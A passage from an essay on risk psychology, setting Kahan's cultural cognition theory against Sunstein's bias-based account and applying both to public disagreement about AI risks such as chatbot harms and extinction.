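The legal scholar Dan Kahan has a more basic objection to explaining disputes by biases that everyone shares. If everybody relies on availability, it is unclear why one part of the public fears a hazard and another doesn't. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) raised this objection in *Fear of Democracy*, a review of a later book by Sunstein. Sunstein attributed many public fears to quick, intuitive thinking and wanted independent experts to have more power over risk regulation.

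Sunstein's approach works best when the public disagrees with experts. In the late 1980s, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that radioactive waste was among the public's top five health concerns, while its experts did not rank it at all. The experts considered indoor radon a high risk, but the public ranked it near the bottom. But Kahan and his colleagues pointed out that many disputes, including those over climate change, guns and nuclear power, divide the public itself.

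A proposed alternative explanation is cultural cognition, the theory that people tend to adopt factual beliefs about risk that fit the values of their group. For example, someone who distrusts big business is more likely to believe that a factory is poisoning the river than someone who admires entrepreneurs is.

In his reply, *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) argued that cultural cognition is a product of people's limited powers of reasoning, not an alternative explanation. He thought that cultural differences arise largely from two mechanisms, one of which involves social influence. He also argued that officials should not neglect citizens' values but may ignore their factual errors.

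The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), in which Kahan looks back on ten years of research, describes several studies where people who scored highest on measures of careful, effortful thinking were the most divided over climate change, fracking and carrying concealed handguns. If Sunstein were right, they should have disagreed less than other people. The studies are good evidence against the idea that people disagree about these subjects because they don't think hard enough.

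It is weaker evidence against shared biases in general. Two people can use the same heuristic and reach different conclusions because they remember different examples. If one person's friends talk about chatbot suicides and another's about rogue agents, availability will lead them to worry about different risks. YouGov's finding that concern about extinction rose among liberals but not conservatives fits this explanation as well as it fits Kahan's. Repeating Kahan's test with questions about AI would help distinguish the two. If careful thinkers in different political groups were further apart than less careful ones, simple availability would be a less likely explanation.

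Kahan's theory of cultural cognition would also change how to interpret the podcast study, in which only 11% of the points where guests' reasoning diverged concerned values. The theory predicts that people express their values through factual claims, so a guest's forecast about superintelligence might partly reflect their attitude to technology companies. But this makes the theory hard to test on recorded arguments, because almost any factual disagreement could be a disguised conflict of values.

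Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, replied to Sunstein that cultural worldviews affect experts' assessments as well as the public's. They argued that a democracy cannot simply dismiss popular views of risk as failures of reasoning. Like Slovic's earlier defense of laypeople's judgments, this argument supports claims about consent better than it supports estimates such as "the risk is 10%" or "the risk is zero". Someone who accepts either estimate because their friends do would have accepted it whether or not it was true, so the debunking argument applies to cultural cognition too.

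### Using the psychology fairly

A fair critic who discounts fear of extinction because doom is often in the headlines will also discount alarm about chatbots because lawsuits are too, unless research shows that one kind of headline distorts judgment more. A practical method, suggested by Wang and Jeon's third study, is to write down how much a bias has probably affected one's own estimate while judging its effect on an opponent's.

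The critic also needs evidence of how much a bias inflates a concern, because that determines how much to discount it. Suppose research showed that films about killer robots double people's estimates of extinction risk. Someone who put the risk at 10% should lower it to 5%, which still means 400 million expected deaths. Or suppose news coverage makes chatbot crises seem ten times as common as they are. A reader who thinks one user in 10,000 has had such a crisis should lower that to one in 100,000, which is still 5,000 people if there are 500 million users.

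Finally, the critic has to say what an unbiased judgment would look like. For a ranking of hazards, the benchmark might be expected loss, with the probabilities stated, or a rule that some rights violations come first regardless of expected loss. Readers who reject the benchmark can then dispute it directly instead of arguing about who is biased.

Both camps can accept consistency as a benchmark. For example, the contradictory medians in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers cannot both be right, whatever the true probability is. But we cannot tell from the inconsistency which median to change, or whether the true risk is higher than both.

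Yudkowsky advises refuting an opponent's factual errors before discussing their psychology. For example, transcripts contradict Harari's story about GPT-4, and this corrects the error whether people believed the story because of films, fluent chatbots or a trusted speaker.
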